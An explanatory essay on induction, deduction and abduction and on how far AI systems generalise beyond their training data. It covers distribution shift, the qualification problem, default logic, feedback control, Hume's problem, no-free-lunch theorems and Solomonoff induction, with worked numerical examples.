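# Induction, unexpected circumstances and how far AI generalises beyond its training

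## What do induction, deduction and generalisation beyond training mean?

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, or to a general rule that covers both. Its conclusion can be false even if every observation behind it is correct. Deduction is inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. The distinction matters in artificial intelligence because people can write a machine's rules themselves or have a program extract them from examples. Most AI systems in use today rely mainly on examples. People then use these systems on cases that were not among the examples, and a system generalises to the extent that it gets those cases right.

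Designers cannot list in advance everything a car, a diagnostic program or a household robot will encounter. When something unlisted turns up, the system can apply rules it already has, infer new rules from what it observes, or recognise that it cannot handle the situation and stop. According to an old argument in the field, no system can be robust in unfamiliar settings without inferring new rules, which is called induction. Judging this argument requires care because several of the key terms have more than one meaning.

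### Deduction, induction and abduction

A commuter takes the number 12 bus to work. The timetable lists the hospital as a stop for every number 12, so she concludes that the number 12 now pulling up will stop there. This is deduction. Without a timetable, she could rely on experience. She has ridden the number 12 forty times and it stopped at the hospital every time, so she concludes that all number 12 buses stop there. This is induction, and her conclusion may be wrong. If the forty-first bus drives past the hospital, she might guess that roadworks have closed the stop. This is abduction, which means proposing a hypothesis because it would explain an observation. Other hypotheses would also explain it: the driver may have forgotten to stop, or the commuter may have boarded a number 21 by mistake.

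*A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Harmelen and ten Teije, 2019) defines deduction and induction formally. Deduction starts from a set of general formulae T and derives a specific conclusion φ, written T ⊢ φ. Induction starts from specific observations φ₁, …, φₙ and looks for a T from which they all follow. The paper also reports a newer description of learning as compression. For example, forty observations of the number 12 bus stopping at the hospital can be compressed into one general sentence, from which deduction then derives predictions. The formal definition of induction allows more than one T for the same observations. "Every number 12 stops at the hospital" entails all forty, and so does "every number 12 stops at the hospital until the roadworks begin".

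In deduction, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Induction and abduction lack this property, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains, so one extra fact can make a reasonable conclusion unreasonable. But deduction guarantees a true conclusion only when its premises are true. *Towards LOGIGLUE* (Luo, Kumbhar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of logical reasoning in language models, calls a conclusion valid if the premises fully support it, and sound if the premises are also true. If a commuter validly deduces from last year's timetable that the bus will stop at her stop, and it drives past, she can deduce that something she believed is false, but not which belief it was.

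The word "abduction" has changed meaning. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined it, meant the forming of explanatory hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, he thought the other two inferences come afterwards. Deduction derives testable consequences from the hypothesis (if roadworks have closed the stop, the number 14 should drive past it as well), and induction assesses the hypothesis by how many of those consequences come true. Most philosophers now use "abduction" to mean inference to the best explanation, a way of justifying a hypothesis that has already been proposed. Peirce's sense is more useful for a machine that faces a surprise, because the machine needs hypotheses before it can rank them. The modern sense also has a well-known weakness here, since the best available explanation may be only "the best of a bad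 lot", as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen put it.

The line between induction and abduction is blurry in practice. Someone who has met many elephants, all of them grey, may conclude that all elephants are grey from the count alone, or because a general rule would best explain the count. Some philosophers treat induction as a special case of abduction. AI researchers use these terms even more loosely. In one example that Luo and colleagues label inductive, Timothy has a son James, James has a brother John, and the task is to work out how John is related to Timothy. The learner has to use induction to pick up from many cases the rule that brothers share a father, but applying the rule to John is deduction.

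### Training as the choice of a rule

Training a machine-learning system is induction by arithmetic. The designer picks a family of candidate rules f, such as all straight lines or all possible settings of a neural network, and a loss function l that measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the right answer is y. The training procedure then searches the family for a rule with a low average loss on the examples:

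average loss = (1/n) · [ l(f(x₁), y₁) + … + l(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. The designer wants a low expected loss over the whole population of cases, which nobody can collect. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes the average over the examples as a stand-in for the expectation over the population. The average is a good substitute if the examples are plentiful and the later cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples, called the training distribution. The textbook treats this as the default assumption and illustrates it with a cat door. A company trains a detector on pictures of cats and dogs, ships it inside the door, and never updates it.

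Developers normally hold back some examples and measure the rule's error on them. This test catches a rule that has only memorised its training cases, but not a failure of the same-distribution assumption, because the held-back examples come from the same source as the training examples. The textbook describes a company that added images from a game engine to the training data of a roadside detector for self-driving cars. The detector did very well on test images from the engine but failed badly in a real car, because it had learned to recognise the one simple texture the engine used for every roadside.

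A case small enough to work by hand shows how large the gap can be. Let the true relation be y = x², let the training inputs spread evenly over the range from 0 to 1, and let the candidate rules be the straight lines y = ax + b. The line with the smallest average squared error is the one whose errors average to zero, both as they stand and after multiplication by x. That gives two equations:

1/3 = a/2 + b

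1/4 = a/3 + b/2

The solution is a = 1 and b = −1/6, so the best line is y = x − 1/6. Its error at any point is x² − x + 1/6. Inside the range, the error is largest at the two ends, where it is 1/6, or about 0.17. At x = 3 the true value is 9 and the line gives 2.83, so the error is about 6.2, which is 37 times the largest error inside the range. More examples between 0 and 1 would not help, because this is already the best line for an unlimited number of them. Testing the line on held-back examples from the same range would not reveal the problem.

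Interpolation is predicting at inputs that lie among the observed ones, and extrapolation is predicting beyond them. The straight line interpolates tolerably but extrapolates badly. Using a richer family of rules that includes x² would not be enough to fix this, because the family would also include other curves that fit the same observations. Suppose the only observations are at x = 0, ½ and 1. The curve x² passes through all three points, and so does x² + x(x − ½)(x − 1). Between 0 and 1 the two curves never differ by more than 0.05, yet at x = 3 they give 9 and 24. The observations favour neither curve, so the choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well.

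It is easy to see where interpolation ends when there is only one input. It is much harder with a photograph, which has one input per pixel, because almost any new photograph falls outside the region that the training photographs enclose. This is one reason researchers usually talk about probability instead. They call an input or task out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is very rare or impossible under the training distribution.

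### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a system was trained on and the one it meets in use. Writing P for probability, x for the input, y for the right answer and u for a variable missing from the data, the main kinds are these:

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | A classifier of pet photographs receives cartoons |
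| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | An illness spreads, with the same symptoms as before |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | Sometimes P(x) | The same soft drink has another name in another region |
| Shift in an unrecorded variable | P(u) | P(x and y given u) | A heart-disease model that lacks smoking data receives recent smokers |

The straight line at x = 3 is a case of covariate shift, because the inputs changed while the relation y = x² stayed the same. The damage from such a shift depends on whether the training data contained any cases of the new kind. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) shows this with models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job. A model trained only on people up to the age of 25 reached 66% accuracy on the general population. Its training data had no older people to give more weight to, so it needed new data from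 them to reach 73%. In a second test, the training data over-represented young people but included some older people, and giving the older people more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

Label shift is milder, but it still changes how likely each label is for a given input. Suppose that 80% of people with flu have a certain cough, and 10% of people without flu have it. If 5% of patients have flu, a patient with the cough has about a 30% chance of having flu. In an epidemic where half the patients have flu, the chance is 89%. The illness has not changed, but a program that learned its odds in the quiet season will greatly underestimate the chance of flu during the epidemic. If the classifier is reasonably accurate and there are no new kinds of label, developers can estimate the new label frequencies from its predictions and correct for them.

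Concept shift, a change in the relation between input and answer, is worse. In an example from the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a word that used to express disapproval becomes slang for approval, and a program that rates the mood of reviews now mistakes praise for criticism. Sometimes the system itself causes the shift. In the textbook's hypothetical example, a lender uses a model in which Oxford shoes predict repayment and sneakers predict default. Once the lender acts on these predictions, all applicants wear Oxfords but repay no better than before. In the extreme case, the labels for cats and dogs are swapped while the pictures stay the same, and no method could detect the change from the pictures alone. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind for any inductive model, since no model can be robust to arbitrary changes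 in the relation between input and answer.

Changes in that relation are rarely arbitrary, though, and often happen because an unrecorded third variable has changed. The heart-disease example comes from *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020), but the figures here are invented. Suppose that heart disease develops in 10% of obese people who do not smoke and 30% of those who do, and that a fifth of the obese people in the training data smoke. A model with data on obesity but not on smoking will learn the average, 14%. Among obese people in a rehabilitation centre full of recent smokers, the true figure is 30%, but the model still predicts 14%. The effect of smoking on the heart has not changed, but the model averaged over smokers and non-smokers in proportions that no longer hold.

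This kind of shift comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by "unexpected", because a designer who had expected smoking to matter would have recorded it. Monitoring the inputs may not reveal the shift, because each patient's record at the centre can look just like records from the training data. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, point out that the usual methods assume either that P(y given x) stays fixed or that P(x given y) does. If the hidden variable influences both x and y, both assumptions can fail. In their simulated example, y rises with x within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope because the hidden variable differs between environments.

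In the census study, a model trained in West Virginia without any data on education reached 61% accuracy in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. About 6 of the 8 percentage points of accuracy it lost came from a change in the relation between the recorded inputs and employment. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, still without any training data from Maryland. The researchers had set up the problem, so they knew that education was missing. An analyst who did not know this would have to think of education as a possible explanation for the lost accuracy. This step is called abduction, and the training procedure does not do it.

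The repair also depended on education varying within West Virginia. If everyone in the training data had left school at sixteen, no learner could have worked out the effect of education from that data. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, an early paper on the problem, describes algorithms that keep a window of recent examples they still treat as reliable, store descriptions of earlier situations, and reuse a description when its situation returns. Reusing descriptions suits seasons and other recurring situations. When a situation is new, the algorithm has no stored description to reuse and has to learn from whatever examples it can get at the time.

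### Degrees of generalisation

One way to grade generalisation is by distance from the training data. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a scale that also considers what the designers foresaw. Local generalisation means handling new cases from a known distribution within a known task, given plenty of examples. The cat door needs only this level. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of tasks and surroundings without further human help, including situations the designers did not foresee. Chollet's examples are a fully self-driving car and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. The only examples he could give of this were living creatures, above all humans.

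Chollet adds the condition that the situation should be new to the developers as well as to the system. A self-driving car that handles its first flood by following a rule its programmers wrote for floods doesn't meet this condition, because the programmers foresaw the situation. For the same reason, he distrusts skill as a measure of intelligence. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle a different task. He designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills instead.

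Chollet's scale describes levels of generalisation but has no measurement for where one level ends and the next begins. For example, a learner that had settled on the rule x² would be right at x = 3. This is more than local generalisation as he defines it, but it hardly amounts to handling a broad category of tasks.

### When is a task outside the training data?

When a model's training set is small and known, checking whether a case is new is tedious but possible. Older image research made this simpler by training on a closed list of categories and testing on categories left off the list. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that process images and text together, argues that this method fails for models trained on material from the open web. Their training data has no closed list of categories, so nobody can properly define what would lie outside it or verify that a given picture does. Text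 raises the same difficulty, because the training data may lack a question's exact wording but contain a translation of it or a solved version with different numbers. Outsiders usually cannot check, since developers seldom publish the data.

Researchers have two main ways round this. One is to train a model on data they fully control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) takes this approach with a small language model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no spelling mistakes. The researchers then put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words. The model processes text one character at a time, so a typo cannot also change how the text splits into word fragments. Any typo is almost certainly new to this model, and the researchers can set exactly how far the text departs from the training data. The drawback is that the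 result comes from a toy model.

The other way is to test large models as they are on tasks that must be rare in their training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) does this with esoteric programming languages, which hardly anyone uses for practical work, and compares the results with performance in mainstream languages. This tests the systems people care about, but their training data may still include relevant examples, since manuals and sample programs for many esoteric languages are on the web. If a model does well in an obscure language, it may have generalised, or it may have had examples that nobody noticed. If it does badly there but well in a mainstream language, unfamiliarity is a likely cause, although some of these languages are awkward by design and would slow down an expert too.

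### Two separate questions

Tests of this sort can show whether today's systems generalise well enough, though the answer can change with the next model. They do little to settle whether induction is necessary for coping with the unexpected, because that question is about any system that anyone could build. Someone could be convinced that induction is indispensable and think current networks are poor at it, or think highly of the networks and still believe that a sufficiently detailed rule book with an emergency stop would be enough.

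Russell's *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction* (1986) gives the classic argument that induction is necessary. It argues that all knowledge of the world must ultimately come from observation, and that rationality would be impossible without some way to fill the gaps between observations, because acting rationally requires predicting the results of one's actions. On this account, people learn general rules by induction and then apply them by deduction where their knowledge is incomplete. The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, whether or not one shares Hume's doubt that anything can justify the inductive step, but it doesn't settle who must do the induction, or when. A commuter with a timetable can rely on what other people know about the buses, without taking forty rides to learn it herself. Engineers can likewise study the world first and give a machine only the finished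 rules. The disputed claim is therefore narrower than Russell's, namely that the machine itself must be able to infer new rules after it is deployed.

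## Can a system cope with the unexpected by deduction alone?

Written out step by step, the case that a machine must infer new rules after deployment looks like this:

1. Deduction only draws out what its premises already contain.
2. No finite set of rules covers every circumstance.
3. A machine that works long enough in the open world will therefore meet a circumstance its rules do not cover.
4. To cope with it, the machine needs new premises.
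5. New premises about the world have to come from observation, and so from induction.

To cope here means to reach an acceptable result, which need not be the best one.

The last step is the weakest, because observing something is different from inferring a rule from it. Suppose the commuter sees a notice at the hospital stop saying that buses now stop at Mill Lane. She then has a new premise and can deduce where to wait without generalising from earlier rides. She could also phone the bus company. A machine with fixed rules can likewise get new premises from its sensors and from people. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that the missing premise is sometimes a general rule that nobody can supply in time. How often that happens depends on how much the original rules can cover.

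### Why rule books run out

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences of logic and choose its actions by deduction. *Circumscription* (1980) describes an obstacle that came up immediately. A rule for crossing a river by rowboat has to require that the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. Someone can always think of another condition, even after the rule has become almost impossible to apply. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. If the designer lists only a few conditions, the rule is false and deductions from it can go wrong. A very long list brings the rule closer to the truth, but the machine cannot check every condition before crossing.

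McCarthy illustrates the problem with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat. Someone proposes walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. When he is told the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. His logic is fine, because the intended solution does not follow deductively from the puzzle, even with everything people ordinarily know about boats added to it.

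One simple remedy is the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the database does not imply as false. Brachman and Levesque (2005) explain it in *Defaults* with a flight guide that lists direct flights from Cleveland to Toronto and from Toronto to North Bay. A strictly deductive program asked about a direct flight from Cleveland to North Bay would have to answer "I don't know", because the guide does not list the flights that do not exist. Under the closed-world assumption, the program adds "not p" for every simple fact p that it cannot deduce, so it answers "no".

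This is reasonable for flights, since airlines list their flights. It works poorly for obstacles, because it assumes that the only obstacles are those somebody wrote down. It can also lead to contradictions when information is incomplete. If a program is told only that the fault is in the brakes or the steering, it can deduce neither, so it adds "not the brakes" and "not the steering", which together contradict what it was told.

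Expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, ran into these limits in practice. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, calls them brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations. His main example is MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. When used as intended, it scored as well as experts in bacterial disease. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of untreated diarrhoea long before then.

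MYCIN failed differently on bacteria that its designers had not included. Scientists came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and for any new bacterium it displayed "unrecognized response". That is much safer than the cholera advice, because the doctor at least knows to look elsewhere. Neither failure proves that every rule book would fail to cover some case. One more rule would have fixed the cholera case, but the designers missed it even though they were experts working in a narrow field.

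### General premises and open worlds

The qualification problem is worst when rules are specific. A more general premise can cover cases that nobody imagined. Zeng and Davis (2022), in *Physical Reasoning in an Open World*, give the example of a block of flats that suddenly collapses. Someone who has never heard of such a collapse, and would not have thought it possible, can still infer that the people inside are probably badly hurt or dead, because they know that heavy things injure the people they fall on.

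Zeng and Davis also wrote a small program that reasons deductively about blocks, containers and lids from a description that may leave out some events. One of its rules is that if an object is in a lidded container at one time and not in it at a later time, someone must have taken off the lid in between. Suppose someone puts a block in a box and closes the lid, and nobody opens the box before a certain time. The program can prove that the block is still inside at that time. It cannot prove that the box is where it was, because someone may have carried it away. If the box had no lid, the program would not conclude that the block was still inside, although a closed-world program would, since the description does not mention anyone removing it.

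So deduction does not need a complete description of the world, but here it does need the premise that nobody opened the lid, which a robot would often have trouble establishing. The rules are also true only because they describe a very simple world, in which any open container can hold any object. Zeng and Davis point out that a real birdcage holds a canary, but an ant can crawl out of it and a gorilla will not fit. A more realistic program would need rules about shapes, sizes and materials, and the list of qualifications would start to grow again.

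### Default logic

People mostly get by without completing such lists. They assume that the boat works until they learn otherwise, and default logic makes this habit precise. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treats default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default rule has three parts, usually written

(α : β) / γ

and it means "if α is known and nothing known contradicts β, conclude γ". For example, if Tweety is a bird and nothing contradicts her flying, conclude that she flies. If the program then learns that Tweety is a penguin, and it knows that penguins do not fly, it withdraws the conclusion. The rules have stayed the same throughout, so the program has changed its mind without learning a new rule. Logicians call reasoning that can lose conclusions in this way non-monotonic.

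McCarthy's own version, circumscription, lets a program conjecture that the only obstacles to an action are those its facts imply. *Overcoming Unexpected Obstacles* (McCarthy, 2001) applies this to a traveller flying from Glasgow to Moscow via London. The program has facts about the flights, a rule that flying requires a ticket, and rules about what happens when someone loses or buys one. From these it infers that the planned flights will get the traveller to Moscow. Without changing any earlier premise, McCarthy then adds the fact that the traveller loses the ticket in London. The program can no longer infer that the original plan will work, but it can infer that buying another ticket in London and then flying on will work.

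This is a good counterexample to the claim that coping with an obstacle always requires a new general rule. It is a weaker example of coping with the unexpected because, although losing the ticket upset the plan, McCarthy had already supplied the rule for replacing it. He also had no satisfactory way to handle conditions that nobody would think to list, such as the traveller being dressed. He called the whole note tentative because he had heard that its formalism was incorrect.

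Default logic also does not show that deduction alone is enough, because default reasoning isn't deduction. Its premises can all be true and its conclusion false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains. It adds an option that the original argument left out, fallible reasoning from rules the machine already has. But defaults can conflict. In the standard example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, and so presumably a pacifist, but also a Republican, and so presumably not. The program must then pick a side or draw no conclusion. And in full default logic, no procedure is guaranteed to confirm every conclusion that follows, even with unlimited time, because the program would have to check that nothing it knows contradicts the default.

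### A controller that cancels an unknown disturbance

Engineers have a counterexample that involves no logic at all. Let a car's cruise control aim at a speed r while the car travels at speed v, so that the error is e = r − v. Let u be the acceleration the controller asks the motor for, and let d be a constant deceleration that the designer did not predict. In a simplified model, the speed changes at the rate

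v′ = u − d

A proportional controller sets u = K·e, where K is a fixed positive number. The speed settles when u equals d, which leaves an error of d/K. On a 5% slope, d is about 0.5 metres per second squared, so with K = 0.25 per second the car ends up 2 metres per second too slow. To remove this error, the engineer adds an integral term z, which accumulates past errors:

u = K·e + z, with z′ = k·e

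The term z stops changing only when the error is zero, and at that point z has to equal d. To see that the car gets there, differentiate e twice with r and d constant:

e″ + K·e′ + k·e = 0

The disturbance no longer appears in the equation. For any positive K and k, the error dies away whatever the size or cause of d. The designer didn't have to list causes such as a hill, a headwind or a dragging brake.

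The integral term seems to be a very small piece of induction, one that estimates a quantity without inferring any new rule. The quantity is d, which the controller never measures directly. Past errors turn z into an estimate of d, and this estimate helps only if the disturbance continues. If the car comes over the top of the hill, the estimate is suddenly wrong even though every speed reading was correct. That fits the definition of induction as inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. The designer fixed the form of the answer in advance, as a single constant, and the controller only fills in the number. This does not seem to rule out induction, since fitting a straight line only fills in two numbers and everyone counts that as machine learning.

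The simpler proportional controller is then the better counterexample, because it keeps no record of the past and estimates nothing. Making K ten times larger cuts its error on the same slope to 0.2 metres per second, which most drivers would not notice. A fixed rule and a current observation are enough to cope with a disturbance nobody predicted, provided that a small error is acceptable and the motor can respond quickly and strongly enough.

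Both controllers work only if the motor has the effect the designer expected. Suppose someone reconnects an electric motor the wrong way round, so that a command for more speed produces less. The equation with the integral term becomes e″ − K·e′ − k·e = 0, and the error grows instead of shrinking. The controller can cancel a push of unknown size, but it cannot detect that its commands now work backwards.

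### The car at the red light

A failure of this kind is central to *Machines like Us* (2022) by Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque, who have long worked on knowledge representation, the branch of AI that encodes knowledge in symbols. In Penguin Random House's summary, a fully autonomous car on its way to collect groceries comes to a traffic light stuck on red and sits there indefinitely. It can avoid obstacles, keep in lane and calculate routes, but none of that helps. A human driver would soon work out what was happening and find a way round.

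In his review of *Machines Like Us*, the computer scientist Henry Kautz retells the example with two possible explanations. After five minutes at the light, the car might conclude that the signal is broken, turn round and cross at the next intersection. But if it is the Fourth of July and a marching band is approaching, a parade is more likely, and the car should look for a route that avoids it or go to a different shop. Kautz likes the example but doubts that the book's reasoning methods are adequate. Any failed expectation has an unlimited number of possible explanations, and a program needs a consistent way to choose the most likely one. With defaults alone, it would need rules to break ties between explanations under every combination of conditions, and twenty yes-or-no conditions already have more than a million combinations. Kautz therefore wants the program to reason with probabilities.

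McCarthy had answered a similar proposal in 1980. He argued that people think of the normal case first and do not assign a probability to a sea monster before it has occurred to them. Each of them is right about part of the task, since probabilities help to rank explanations once the program has some, and McCarthy's point concerns how it gets them. Kautz's remedy also reintroduces induction, because the natural way to learn how often signals break is to count cases, although the engineers could do the counting before the car leaves the factory.

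The example is weaker evidence that machines need to learn than it first appears. A general rule such as "if a route stays blocked for five minutes, treat it as closed and find another" would get the car moving without it having to work out why the route was blocked. In a parade, the car might try several closed streets before finding an open one, which is clumsy but acceptable for a grocery trip.

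Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as "the ability to make effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" for practical goals. In their account, people follow routines until something unusual happens. Common sense then supplies a quick, plausible explanation or a next action, and slower analysis takes over if that fails. They do not claim that the car needs to learn a new rule at the light. They think AI researchers have concentrated on collecting knowledge and neglected the question of when and how a system should use it, which neither millions of extra facts nor a larger training set would settle.

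This argument opposes relying on training alone, but it still allows induction a large role. Brachman and Levesque say that people learn most of the basis of common sense from experience, and they include learning in their proposed research programme. Their evidence that trained systems are brittle dates from 2021 and earlier, so it is weak evidence about current ones. In a later interview, TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, they were already cautiously excited about how well language models found connections in text.

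### When a machine has to infer new rules

For any single surprise, somebody could have written a premise to cover it. A designer who had thought of the reversed motor could have given the car two premises, that the motor is connected either normally or in reverse and that the connection does not change during a trip. The car could then deduce which it was from one touch of the accelerator. Without the second premise, the same test would support only an inductive conclusion about the next touch. Induction is therefore never logically necessary for a particular surprise. The claim that induction is necessary has to be about surprises taken together, and it rests on the qualification problem, which is a well-supported observation that people are bad at completing lists of such premises, though nobody has proved it as a theorem.

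A narrower version of the claim holds. A machine needs to infer a new rule for itself when its premises and current observations are consistent with several ways the world might work, no single action would be acceptable in all of them, and nobody can tell it in time which is right. Stopping and asking for help count as actions, so a machine that can safely do either has less need of induction. When all three conditions hold, a machine that only deduces might choose an acceptable action by luck, but it could not do so reliably.

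Many surprises do not meet these conditions. A lost ticket or a street parade is an unexpected event in a world that still works as the designer thought, and a steep hill is a familiar kind of disturbance of unknown size. The hard cases are those with unfamiliar regularities. For example, a hospital might receive the first patients infected with an unknown bacterium. If one available antibiotic works against every plausible candidate, the doctors can prescribe it without learning anything first. Otherwise they have to try different drugs, compare which patients recover, and use the results to treat the next patient. MYCIN could not have done this, because it never compared the infections of two patients.

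## Can induction from past experience cope with the unexpected?

Doctors who compare the first patients with an unknown infection to decide how to treat the next one assume that the next patient will respond as the others did. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what could justify an assumption like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents his answer as a dilemma. Pure reasoning cannot justify the assumption, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes. Experience cannot justify it either, because anyone who argues that it has worked so far is already assuming that the future will resemble the past. Someone who always expects patterns to break could defend that habit in the same circular way, by arguing that it has mostly failed up to now and so should start to succeed.

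Hume thought people use induction out of custom, and that this custom serves them well. He did not advise anyone to give it up. A machine has no customs until someone builds them in, so its designer has to decide which ones it should have.

Probability theory still requires a choice of assumptions. In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that if an event has happened n times in N trials, the chance that it happens next time is (n + 1)/(N + 2). For the commuter whose bus has stopped at the hospital on all forty rides, this gives 41/42, or about 98%. But the formula assumes that the bus has the same chance of stopping on every ride, independently of the other rides, and that every possible value of that chance was equally likely before the first ride. If roadworks start tomorrow, the chance is no longer fixed and the 98% estimate no longer holds.

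Even if we grant that the future resembles the past, we still have to say in what respect. A person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far should not expect to be under 40 on every later one. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with the invented word "grue", which describes anything that is green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed until later. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but these imply different colours for any emerald first examined after that date.

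Russell considered this a practical problem for AI, since a program that forms its own concepts could easily form one as odd as "grue". He proposed checking each generalisation against broader regularities. A traveller who hears her first Italian speak Italian concludes that Italians in general do. When she learns that his name is Giuseppe, she does not conclude that all Italians are called Giuseppe, because she knows from other countries that compatriots tend to share a language but not a first name. Likewise, experience with other objects gives us reason to doubt that a whole class of stones will change colour on a fixed date. Russell accepted that the broader regularities must ultimately rest on simple counting, so his proposal does not answer Hume, but it does explain how a single observation can sometimes justify a general rule.

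### No free lunch

Machine learning has its own version of Hume's problem, the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain them with bowls of oatmeal in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021). A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose someone has tried and disliked every kind except the two that are hot and bright, one smelly and one not. Four rules still fit, because each of the untried kinds could be tasty or not.

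A learner that guesses "not tasty" for both kinds makes no errors under one of these rules, one error under two of them, and two errors under the last, so it averages one error in two guesses. Any other pair of guesses produces the same error counts across the rules, and so the same average. A learner that expects the opposite of everything it has seen therefore does no worse on average than a sensible one. The theorems extend this result to any number of inputs.

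The result depends on counting all the rules equally, which is a much stronger assumption than it looks. If all 256 rules are equally likely, the label of each kind is an independent coin toss, and the eater learns nothing about the seventh bowl from six bad ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that averaging in this way amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert gave no good reason for it. They keep a weaker conclusion that doesn't need an average, which is that any procedure that draws conclusions from data alone fails in some situation where another procedure succeeds. Every such procedure therefore has an inductive bias that suits some worlds and not others. Mathematicians can still prove that a learner does well relative to the assumptions its designer supplies, but the proof does not cover a surprise that violates those assumptions.

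Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the real world is nothing like the average possible world. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Of all possible strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string, but the researchers compressed the labels of most real data sets they tried to well below their original size. This is good evidence that a preference for simple rules suits the data people collect. It is still evidence from past cases, so it doesn't answer Hume's question of whether the next case will resemble them.

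### Weighting rules by their length

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, turned the preference for simplicity into a formula in 1964. Write every possible rule as a computer program, and give a program of L bits the weight

2^(−L)

so that each extra bit halves the weight. This is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for every bit. The learner drops the programs that contradict its observations and predicts with a weighted average of the rest.

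In the oatmeal case, let the basic program be "no bowl is tasty". Each exception to it costs three more bits, because three bits are enough to pick out one of eight kinds. Only relative weights matter, so the basic program can have weight 1:

| Rule for the two untried kinds | Extra bits | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 1 | 64/81, about 79% |
| Only the smelly one is tasty | 3 | 1/8 | 8/81, about 10% |
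| Only the other one is tasty | 3 | 1/8 | 8/81, about 10% |
| Both are tasty | 6 | 1/64 | 1/81, about 1% |

With the same six observations, the chance that the next untried bowl is bad has risen from 1/2 to 72/81, or 8/9, entirely because of the bias.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) points out that this scheme also handles the exceptions that troubled logicians. "Birds fly, except penguins" is a slightly longer program than "birds fly", so it starts with a lower weight, but it overtakes the simpler rule once the learner sees a penguin stay on the ground.

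The scheme limits how much worse the learner can predict than someone who knew the true rule all along. The learner's loss on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so a fifty-fifty guess has a loss of one bit. If the true rule is a 20-bit program, the learner's average includes at least 2⁻²⁰ times the probability that the rule gives to the sequence. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total loss can exceed that of someone who knew the rule by at most 20 bits, however long the sequence. If the rule is deterministic, the learner can give the actual outcome a probability of one half or less at most twenty times. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves the general version of this bound.

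The learner succeeds quickly in worlds where short rules hold. But the bound limits only the total number of bad surprises, not when they come. Suppose a bridge carries traffic safely for 10,000 days and then collapses. Specifying the day takes only about 14 bits, so the rule is fairly short and the learner will not make many mistakes about it. One of those mistakes may still be a very confident prediction that the bridge will hold on the day it falls. That mistake adds a modest number of bits to the learner's score, which does not measure the harm to people on the bridge.

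A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) notes that in Goodman's puzzle, the odd hypothesis becomes the shorter one if the language has "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words. Likewise, if the basic program for the oatmeal were "only hot, bright bowls are tasty", then "no bowl is tasty" would need two exceptions, and its share would fall from 64/81 to 1/81.

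Solomonoff's defenders reply that an interpreter lets a program in one language run in any other. The interpreter adds a fixed number of bits, which matters less as data accumulates. Rathmanner and Hutter also want to exclude languages with strange built-in preferences, though they admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of a natural one. The reply is reasonable for long sequences but much weaker for an unfamiliar situation, where the machine may have only a handful of observations and the fixed number of bits can determine its answer.

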